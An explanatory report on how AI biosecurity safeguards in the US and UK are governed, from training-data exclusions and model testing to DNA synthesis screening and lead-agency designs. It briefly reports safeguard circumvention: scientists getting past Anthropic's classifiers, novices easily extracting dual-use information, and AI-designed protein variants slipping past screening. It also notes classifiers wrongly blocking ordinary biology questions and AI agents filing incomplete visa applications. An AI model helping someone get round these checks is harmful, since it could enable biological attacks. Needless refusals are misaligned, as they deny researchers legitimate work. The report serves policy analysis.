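# Governance structures for biosecurity safeguards on AI systems

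## Which safeguards exist and who controls them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help biologists search the literature, plan experiments and design proteins. Some of the same help could serve someone trying to make a biological weapon. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. An AI biosecurity safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use an AI system to cause biological harm, or easier to notice and stop attempts to do so.

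AI companies, DNA suppliers, research funders, laboratories and health agencies each control some of these safeguards, and no single body runs them all. The United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The one programme with enforceable penalties covers only certain agents and toxins. The safeguards form a series of control points between an idea and an outbreak, and at each point some body can stop, slow or notice misuse.

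### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many kinds of task, including biology. Large companies make the strongest ones, and most people use them through the companies' own services. AI-enabled biological tools are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or genomes. Researchers at the Arc Institute, Stanford University and elsewhere built one such tool, Evo 2, and trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs.

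Academic groups build many biological tools and often publish them. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, and RAND Europe found 1,107 such tools across 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that 82.5% of those 57 had at least one open-source component. Tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to get, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.

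A chatbot can decline a request because it is written in ordinary language, from which the model can infer something about what the user wants. A genome model receives a string of letters representing DNA and continues it. Chan and colleagues argue that refusal therefore suits biological tools poorly, which leaves developers to rely on controls outside the model, such as limits on access and checks on output. These controls work only if the developer still runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw.

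The two kinds of model also work together. AI agents are general-purpose models that plan and use other software with little supervision, and they can already choose and operate some biological tools for a person who lacks the training. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, concludes that protections inside a single biological tool will probably not be enough when an agent is the user. A company may therefore test its model, find it acceptable, and still miss what the model can do with somebody else's tool.

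### From training data to treatments

The earliest control point is the training data. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further, so the omission makes that ability harder to obtain but does not rule it out. The National Academies also caution, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), that a model without data on harmful agents may be worse at vaccine design.

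Developers test a model's capabilities before release. Government institutes also test models, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One widely used test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. A company's policy may set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, but the industry has no standard thresholds.

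Once the public can use a general-purpose model, developers rely on refusals and filters. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block suspicious questions or answers. It is hard to judge how strict these safeguards should be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, the Hindustan Times reports. Filters also do not stop everyone. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some working scientists had got round its safeguards, though it did not claim that they meant harm. OpenAI offers vetted outsiders up to $50,000 to find weaknesses in its biological filters.

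Filters meant to stop terrorists can also block vaccine researchers, which is partly why companies have added user vetting. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes and monitor how accounts behave. Vetting can also delay legitimate research. Expert researchers who wanted to use the protein-structure model AlphaFold3 for an mpox vaccine could not get access at first, because its developers had planned to block design work on certain viral sequences. One of the scientists told the National Academies that they had waited several weeks.

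A design made on a computer becomes physical when someone makes the DNA, which laboratories commonly order from commercial suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Most large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has set voluntary screening standards since 2009. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a firmer policy. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The rule does not cover buyers without federal funding. Earlier that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic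 and many scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

Laboratory rules govern what people may do with the material. In the United States, these rules combine federal law, federal guidance and self-governance. A federal policy of July 2026 ended government support for defined kinds of "dangerous gain of function" research, roughly work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify such an agent based on computer work. It does not cover purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern takes part, so a university group that trains a new genome model will usually fall outside it.

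If all the earlier safeguards fail, health agencies may still notice an outbreak through biosurveillance, the collection of health, animal and environmental data to spot outbreaks early. HealthMap, a system that sifts public reports from around the world, flagged early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of pneumonia of unknown cause. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list two British efforts: genetic sequencing in hospitals for rapid bedside detection, and a "Biothreats Radar" for integrated reporting.

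Vaccines and treatments are the last safeguard, and AI plainly helps with them. In 2020, scientists waited about six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence for the structure of its spike protein, on which vaccine design depends. The National Academies judge that current tools could predict a similar structure in hours. Manufacturers still have to make the doses, and the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* counts the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory at Harwell among the year's progress.

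Chan and colleagues list the main actors along this chain and the gap each leaves. The table adapts their list to follow the order of the control points and adds what each actor cannot see from its own position.

| Control point | Who holds it | What that body cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developers; scientists who publish data sets | What other people later teach a published model |
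| Model testing | Developers; CAISI and UK AISI | Models that nobody submits; how far a test score predicts laboratory success |
| Refusals and filters | Companies that run general-purpose models | What the same person asks a rival's model, or a copy on a private computer |
| User vetting | AI companies; cloud providers | What an approved user does away from the service |
| Synthesis screening | DNA suppliers; makers of benchtop machines | The AI session behind an order; orders with other suppliers |
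| Laboratory rules | Research institutions, funders, regulators | Work outside funded or registered laboratories |
| Biosurveillance | Public health agencies | Preparations for an attack; outbreaks where few people get tested |
| Vaccines and treatments | Health agencies; manufacturers | Which agent will appear, until surveillance identifies it |

### How much AI helps, and how large the risk is

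Estimates of the danger differ widely because there have been very few successful biological attacks to learn from. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes their rarity to the fact that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the biological skill. Amodei fears that AI will supply that skill. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Yet Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research group, told The Irish Times that a large-scale incident could come within a year.

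The measurable part of the dispute is uplift, or how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Early studies found little. In OpenAI's 2024 written exercise with 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain that could have been chance. A written exercise by RAND the same year found no significant difference between attack plans that teams produced with and without AI.

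The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet only, and 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

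Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI seriously hindering success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they actually saw, they estimate about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

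Partial progress is more informative. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, a little short of statistical significance) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing the results, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated that the AI group had 1.4 times the success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A real project would be harder, because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

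The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 models fell well short of a fivefold uplift.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices solve biology problems on a computer. The novices worked on eight groups of problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to complex biology, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times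 more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

That last comparison may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Everyone knew whether they had AI, ten people is a small group, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The finding that bears most directly on safeguards is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite the protections in place.

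The two studies are compatible, because answering a question and keeping cells alive are different skills. It is still unclear why the laboratory novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better models will help only slowly, but if the models misled them, better models will remove the obstacle. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later read the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That favours the second, more worrying explanation. Both studies used models from 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic was describing Fable 5 as better than experts at some highly complex biological tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about any model on sale now, though it is good evidence about those available in the summer of 2025.

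### Why separate safeguards need organising

Safeguards controlled by many organizations are less likely to fail together if they work independently. For example, a DNA supplier can refuse an order without an AI company's permission. The problems with dividing control come from each organization's incentives and the limits on what it can know.

A supplier that screens carefully spends money on staff, delays orders, and may lose customers to a cheaper rival, while everybody benefits from any outbreak it prevents. Strict filters likewise annoy an AI company's paying users, and the mpox researchers lost weeks to a precaution that somebody else had chosen. Each body will tend to weigh its own losses and neglect those of the others, unless a rule or a payment corrects the balance. Britain is trying shared funding. The Hindustan Times reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million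 from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The relevant knowledge is also spread across institutions. AI companies are the first to learn what their new models can do, but most people who have handled dangerous pathogens work in government, medicine and universities. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers are not well placed to monitor the broader range of biological tools. When the two kinds of expert work together, safeguards can improve quickly. A team led by Bruce Wittmann found that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised screening methods detected far more of the variants.

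The same episode shows how one layer of safeguards depends on the next. Suppliers' screening became weaker because others had built better design tools, even though the suppliers had not lowered their standards. An AI company that loosens its filters because it expects suppliers to catch the rest is relying on a check that it does not run and may never have tested.

### Three ways to organise them

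In a lead-agency model, one body is accountable for the safeguards as a whole and coordinates the other bodies involved. Companies know where to report a worrying test result, and the legislature knows whom to question after a failure. The lead body doesn't have to do the technical work itself, but it needs the others to share information. Without authority over them, it can only ask them to cooperate.

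A portfolio model manages many measures as one set, each with its own responsible body. Managing them together lets officials compare them, for example by asking whether the next million pounds would do more good in hospital sequencing or in synthesis screening. The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy follows this model. The UK government lists forensic laboratories, biosecurity centres, pandemic planning and work on AI misuse together among its achievements. A portfolio is weakest where departments' responsibilities meet, because each department can assume that a task belongs to the other.

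Under a periodic assessment model, a body reviews the risk at set intervals and adjusts the safeguards accordingly. The model can also include triggers, which are findings or events agreed in advance that oblige a named body to act before the next scheduled review. Hong and colleagues argue for this approach, concluding that biosecurity policy cannot be "a static determination based on current models". Reviews take time and expertise, and they accomplish little unless someone has the power to change the safeguards afterwards.

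Real systems mix these designs. The British strategy is a portfolio with a regular implementation report. In the United States, NIST leads on standards for synthesis screening, while other bodies control AI models, laboratories and disease surveillance.

### A test case

Suppose an American AI company is a few weeks from releasing a general-purpose model. The company's tests indicate that the model crosses a biological capability threshold, meaning that a person with modest training could get substantially further with it than without it. Nobody outside the company knows yet. This situation raises four questions, and the answers depend on how the safeguards are organised.

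A finding that a model has dangerous biological capabilities could be shared with CAISI and UK AISI, which could check it, and with DNA suppliers and health agencies, which might want to prepare. But a detailed account of what the model can do is itself sensitive, so warning many organizations carries a risk.

Congress has enacted no law that gives a federal agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law therefore largely leaves it to the company to decide whether to release an AI system and with which safeguards, and the company stands to lose money if it delays.

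The company bears the cost of postponing a launch and strengthening filters. If it releases the model, part of the remaining burden falls on suppliers, who must screen more carefully, and on public health agencies, which must monitor more closely, though neither had a say in the decision.

The decision about safeguards may need review even if the company hasn't changed its model. A new laboratory trial might find that the safeguards are stricter than necessary. A new biological tool might make them too weak within months, once an agent can operate it.

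## Putting one agency in charge

The company in the test case has a worrying result and no obvious place to send it, and a lead agency would give it one. Governments often name a lead agency, but other departments will follow it only if it has the authority to require action from them.

### What a lead must be able to do

To lead in more than title, an agency needs the power to assign tasks, move or block money, demand information and settle disputes. Without these powers, it can only chair discussions among the other agencies.

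The power to assign tasks lets a lead agency require another department to do something. If officials notice that nobody tracks what people do with published genome models, the lead agency can give the job to a specific department that week. An agency that only chairs meetings would have to raise the gap at the next one and rely on a department to volunteer.

A lead agency can seldom move other departments' funds on its own authority, because the US Congress grants them for particular purposes. But it can still influence budget requests before they reach Congress. For example, the White House drug policy office reviews other agencies' drug-control budgets each year and certifies whether they are adequate, so an agency that neglects the shared plan has an official finding against it.

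For most threats, other government departments hold the information a lead agency needs, but with AI, a private company often holds it. If the agency can only request the information, the company chooses what to share and when, and it may prefer to share late.

Disputes arise even among departments that agree on the goal. For example, the Commerce Department might want a model released with extra filters while the health department wants a delay. A former government official quoted in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* said that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate on their own, and that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge".

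A chair without these powers can still be useful. Regular meetings let departments learn who does what, and many problems go away once the right two people talk. But such a chair is weak when a solution requires a department to give something up.

### The health secretary in the chair

The United States has already tried a chair of this kind in its defences against biological threats. The *National Biodefense Strategy*, which the White House issued in September 2018, brought natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks into one plan. A presidential memorandum issued the same day created a Biodefense Steering Committee and made the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) its chair. The other members were the heads of the Justice, State, Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and of the Environmental Protection Agency. A coordination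 team inside HHS did the daily work.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from all eight agencies about the first year. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) describes a committee that had agencies catalogue their biodefence work but lacked a clear process for acting on the results. Officials from only one of the eight agencies thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities when they found a gap. Others pointed out that a new duty would need money or legal authority from Congress, or would compete with the agency's existing work.

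The committee had little control over money. Officials from four agencies said it had no authority to decide how agencies spent their funds or ranked their programmes, and officials from four agencies were reluctant to divert resources from their core missions to a shared need. HHS asked Congress for $5 million to run the arrangement in the 2020 fiscal year, but its appropriation did not include the money. Some agencies could not spare a full-time person for the coordination team.

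When members disagreed, the committee was supposed to seek consensus and refer anything unresolved to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. In effect, the White House had the final say even though the health secretary chaired the committee. GAO found that neither the committee nor the NSC had written steps for reaching a decision. Officials from two agencies said that turnover among NSC staff had disrupted the work. The presidential memorandum had allowed 120 days to settle milestones, measures of progress and each agency's role, but NSC staff had still not approved them sixteen months after the strategy came out.

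For the catalogue, agencies had to list all their biodefence programmes. Officials from three agencies said the government had never done this across every kind of biological threat. GAO found that short staffing, faulty software and the difficulty of separating biodefence from other spending may have left the data incomplete. The catalogue also focused on federal activity. GAO wanted the team to include what states, companies and others outside the federal government could do, but HHS replied that the memorandum did not formally require the team to analyse this. A lead agency for AI biosecurity that covered only government work would miss most of the field, because AI companies and DNA suppliers run so many of the safeguards.

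These interviews record opinions from an early stage, and a department that wants to keep its money has a reason to describe the committee as weak. GAO was also unable to interview the NSC's own specialists. Still, all eight agencies judged the process for finding gaps at least somewhat well designed. The officials doubted that anyone could act on the results, as one would expect when the chair and some of the members are cabinet secretaries and no one on the committee has authority over the rest.

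GAO recommended, among other things, that HHS write down who makes joint decisions and who enforces them. HHS agreed and said it had drafted charters that were awaiting the steering committee's approval. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* made the same criticism later in 2020. COVID-19 arrived before the committee had been through a full budget cycle. Staff at the White House budget office had expected the committee's guidance to first shape agencies' budget requests in fiscal year 2022. The committee's failure to direct spending is well documented, but nobody can say what it would have achieved with more time.

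### The White House's pandemic office

The Biden administration moved the coordinating role to the White House in October 2022, when it issued a new biodefence strategy and put the NSC in charge of carrying it out. Congress then created a permanent office there, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The White House said the office would advise the president, drive coordination among agencies on biological threats, and help build expertise within government. Those tasks didn't include directing other departments' spending. The office still had an advantage that the health secretary had lacked, because its director worked for the president, the only person who can give orders to every department.

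The office seems to have worked for a while. Brenda Goodman of CNN reported that it once had about 20 people, though NOTUS puts the peak at 15, in 2024. She also reported that it ran the national response to bird flu until 20 January 2025, with regular meetings where agencies shared their plans. It helped that the staff did this full time, whereas under the 2018 arrangement one agency had treated its biodefence reporting as a side duty.

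After the administration changed, everyone in the office had left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health, an online magazine on health policy, although the law still required the government to maintain the office. Sources disagree about who led it in those months. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to run the office and that he resigned. Think Global Health says he never held that post and instead worked at the NSC, which he left in July.

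The office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge on loan from HHS. She had no staff, though a second specialist joined the NSC at about the same time. The White House told NOTUS that three separate councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. On 30 November the health secretary named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Earlier that month, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from the health-policy research organisation KFF, still listed her as director of the pandemic office and listed the post of US Coordinator for Global Health Security as vacant.

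The harm from the vacancy is hard to measure. The country had a record measles outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship during this period, but outbreaks also happen when the office is staffed. The critics NOTUS quotes are former officials, most of them anonymous, and some had worked in the office. Their most specific complaint is that revised guidelines on risky pathogen research are overdue. A 2025 executive order gave the White House science office between 90 and 180 days to revise them, but more than a year later they had not appeared. One former official blamed the constant turnover of the people responsible.

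The United States first gave the lead to an established department, which had little authority over other agencies, and then to a White House office, which was closer to presidential authority but less permanent. Congress can create such an office by law, but a president who doesn't want to use it can leave it empty. Under both arrangements, some tasks were not clearly any agency's responsibility. In a later summary of its biodefence work, GAO noted that agencies ran joint exercises for biological emergencies but did not routinely monitor the results together, so a problem found in one exercise might remain unfixed at the next.

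### Where a lead for AI biosecurity could sit

Members of Congress have argued about which agency should lead on AI since at least April 2024, when Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for dealing with extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks from the most powerful AI models. The senators wanted an oversight body that would be notified of such models during development and license them before release. They left open whether that body would be a new committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

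By December 2024 the four senators had settled on the Commerce Department. With Senator Maggie Hassan, they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Developers would have had to submit their most powerful models to the office for review before releasing them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

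The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not enacted this bill either.

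Both bills would give the lead strong powers over AI companies, especially the power to demand information, which the 2018 committee could not demand from anyone outside government. They would give the lead much less power over other departments. An under secretary of commerce who learned that a new model could help people make a virus would still have to ask the health secretary to prepare hospitals, and the health secretary could decline.

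Because of that problem, others have proposed putting someone above the departments in charge. In its first report, in 2015, the body now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommended giving responsibility for biodefence to the vice president, who has direct access to the president and runs no department with interests of its own. *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) examines how far the government had carried out the commission's proposals and what difference they would have made to the early response to COVID-19. The commission was concerned with biodefence in general, but an AI lead would need the cooperation of many of the same departments.

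Each of the possible homes has something that the others lack.

| Home | What it would bring | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI's model testers; NIST's work on standards for DNA suppliers; control of technology exports | Also has the job of promoting American industry; little experience with dangerous pathogens |
| Energy | National laboratories with powerful secure computers; long practice in guarding weapons secrets | Few ties to hospitals and public health departments |
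| Health and Human Services | Doctors, outbreak investigators and pathogen specialists | Little experience of testing AI models; would supervise research that it also pays for |
| White House | Direct access to the president, who can settle disputes between departments | A small staff that the next president can dismiss |
| New agency | One mission, and powers written to fit it | Needs a law, then years of recruitment |

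Neither of the two bills puts HHS in charge. That is understandable if the main job is testing models, but less so if it is deciding what everyone should do about the results, because much of that work belongs to doctors and public health officials. Any single agency will lack some expertise, so it matters whether the lead agency can count on help from experts elsewhere.

Instead of putting one agency in charge, the government could name a lead for each function, with Commerce leading on testing models and HHS on responding to outbreaks. The United States has drifted towards this arrangement, with NIST in charge of standards for DNA suppliers and CAISI testing models. Specialists then lead the work they know. But somebody still has to settle questions that span functions, such as whether tighter screening by DNA suppliers would let an AI company relax its filters, and no lead has authority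 over the others.

Any national lead also has authority only within its own country. In 2023, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed an international forum on AI and biology. A forum can help developers and governments from several countries agree on common practices, but it cannot compel them, just as the chair of the 2018 committee could not compel the Pentagon.

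### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body for AI (which he prefers to call "super intelligence"), and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to the president's statement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

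Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The published list of names is incomplete and includes no health official. A health agency may have a seat, but none has a leading role.

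The charter, as the Journal described it, directs the Force to review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents. The Force should then recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. Officials told the newspaper that industry would remain the main manager of the risks. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the dangers and opportunities of AI and on the government's proper role in overseeing it. The administration can then extend the Force's work or hand its functions to an agency.

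Biology has had little visible place in the Force's work so far. At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. In an interview after the meeting, Clayton concentrated on espionage, cybersecurity and the protection of services such as water and electricity. The president's council of science advisers, led by Sacks, will study AI risks with help from experts including Nobel laureates, and the study could well cover biological misuse.

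Clayton starts in a better position to settle disputes than the health secretary did in 2018, because the vice president and two of the most powerful cabinet secretaries sit on his committee and he reports directly to the president. His power to assign tasks is less clear. The charter refers to reviews and recommendations, and the published accounts don't mention any control over departments' budgets.

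The power to demand information is the most likely to grow. On 17 October, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority and said the Force was considering mandatory reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected and to stop it happening again. Officials can evidently get a company to cooperate quickly without a new law, at least when the incident is public and embarrassing.

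A duty to report breaches, hacks and harms might not cover a capability found in testing before release, because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the Force wants early notice of biological risk, its reporting rule will have to include test results as well as accidents.

Other departments have begun to organise around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that will organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. Under the memorandum behind it, described in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, prosecutors should notify the task force, if asked, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. An attorney general can require this because the prosecutors work for him, but Clayton has no comparable authority over the Justice Department, let alone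 HHS.

### The case against a lead

One of critics' two main worries about a lead agency is that it adds a layer of administration. Every department still does its old work, but now also attends meetings, answers requests for data and waits for approvals. The first year of the 2018 strategy supports this worry. One agency had to bring in staff from outside biodefence, including its comptroller's office, to complete its data return, and milestones due in four months went unapproved for more than a year. A central body also needs a contact in each department, which can create another layer, as the Justice Department's task force suggests.

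The other worry is that a lead takes on the priorities of its host. Commerce exists partly to help American companies sell things, and a lead based there will hear from those companies regularly. An intelligence chief will tend to see AI as a contest between states. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and a person who believes that will want strong reasons before delaying an American model. A lead in a health department would be drawn away to deal with the latest outbreak or vacancy, as happened when HHS moved the head of the pandemic office to the FDA.

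Supporters can reply that departments have their own priorities whether or not anyone leads them. When GAO asked about shared needs, officials at half the agencies were unwilling to move resources away from their own missions. Without a lead, a biosecurity decision reflects the separate interests of eight departments and several companies, and the public can't tell whose prevailed. A lead's bias is at least visible, and Congress can limit it by writing the lead's duties into law, giving it a budget that its host can't spend on other things, and letting other departments appeal to the White House when they think the lead has put other priorities ahead of safety.

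The objection that a lead agency adds a layer of bureaucracy is strongest when the lead has no powers. The 2018 committee slowed things down because it could collect reports and hold meetings but couldn't settle disputes. A lead that can settle a dispute in two days may save more time than it takes up. No American biodefence lead since 2018 has clearly had that ability, so this part of the reply rests on reasoning rather than experience.

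The reply does not remove the further danger that, if the bodies holding separate safeguards all rely on one coordinator, its collapse will affect all of them. The pandemic office went from a working team to having no staff in about five months. A lead for AI biosecurity would need deputies and written procedures, and the other bodies would need to know what to do if they couldn't reach it.

On this evidence, the choice of lead department matters less than advocates for each department suggest. HHS had the expertise in 2018 but could not use it to direct other agencies' budgets. Commerce or Energy would meet the same resistance unless Congress or the president gave the lead a way to overrule other agencies. The most promising arrangement would probably divide the role between a technical lead in Commerce or Energy, with legal powers over developers, and a named White House official with the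 authority to settle disputes between that lead and the health agencies. This would add a layer of administration, and it would still depend on the president keeping the White House post filled.

### The test case with a lead

Suppose the company finds its dangerous result under the arrangements of late 2026. It can take the result to CAISI or the Super Intelligence Force, but no general federal law requires it to tell either. If it tells the Force, Clayton can call a meeting. Commerce might argue for release with stronger filters, and HHS, if invited, might ask for three months to prepare. Clayton can take the disagreement to the president, but the release remains largely the company's decision, so the president would have to rely mainly on persuasion.

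A lead with all four powers would first require the test results and limit who sees the details. It would order CAISI to check the finding within a week or so. Meanwhile, it would tell HHS to work out what hospitals and laboratories would need, and ask NIST whether the standards for DNA suppliers are still adequate. The lead could assign these tasks to government bodies without any authority over the company.

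The lead agency could order a company to delay the release only if Congress had passed something like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the company would then lose sales because of a government decision. If the lead agency allowed the release, health agencies would need money within weeks for extra monitoring. A federal budget request takes many months, so the lead agency would need a reserve that Congress had already approved. HHS asked for $5 million to run the 2018 arrangement and did not get it.

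## Government bodies that test AI models

To order a check within a week, a government needs people who can test a leading AI model and a company that will hand it over. CAISI is mainly responsible for this testing in the United States, and UK AISI in Britain. Both test unreleased models only with the developer's agreement. The European Commission has been able to compel developers to cooperate only since August 2026.

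Outside testing is useful partly because a company that tests its own model has an interest in launching it on schedule. Officials can also compare rival companies' models before release, which no single company can do.

### From access to findings

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

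Developers frequently give testers a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, and someone who later bypasses the filters might get that answer. Testers therefore need the unprotected version to measure what the model can do, and the ordinary version to measure how hard the filters are to defeat.

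CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to draw on specialists it doesn't employ itself. These experts from across government can join evaluations and regularly give feedback. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and HHS, including the National Institutes of Health. A virologist from one of these bodies can read a model's advice and judge whether it would work in the lab, which a multiple-choice score does not show.

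Health officials may have become less central since then. When Commerce renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, it made biosecurity one of the institute's subjects and named the bodies it should work with: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. HHS is not on that list, as reported in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The omission may mean little, because the taskforce carried on, but HHS would have to prepare hospitals and is not guaranteed access to the test results.

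Some testing takes place in classified settings, which the 2026 agreements allow. Evaluators in these settings can use what the government knows about weapons programmes to write questions that they could not make public. But a company whose staff lack clearance may learn that its model did badly without learning exactly where.

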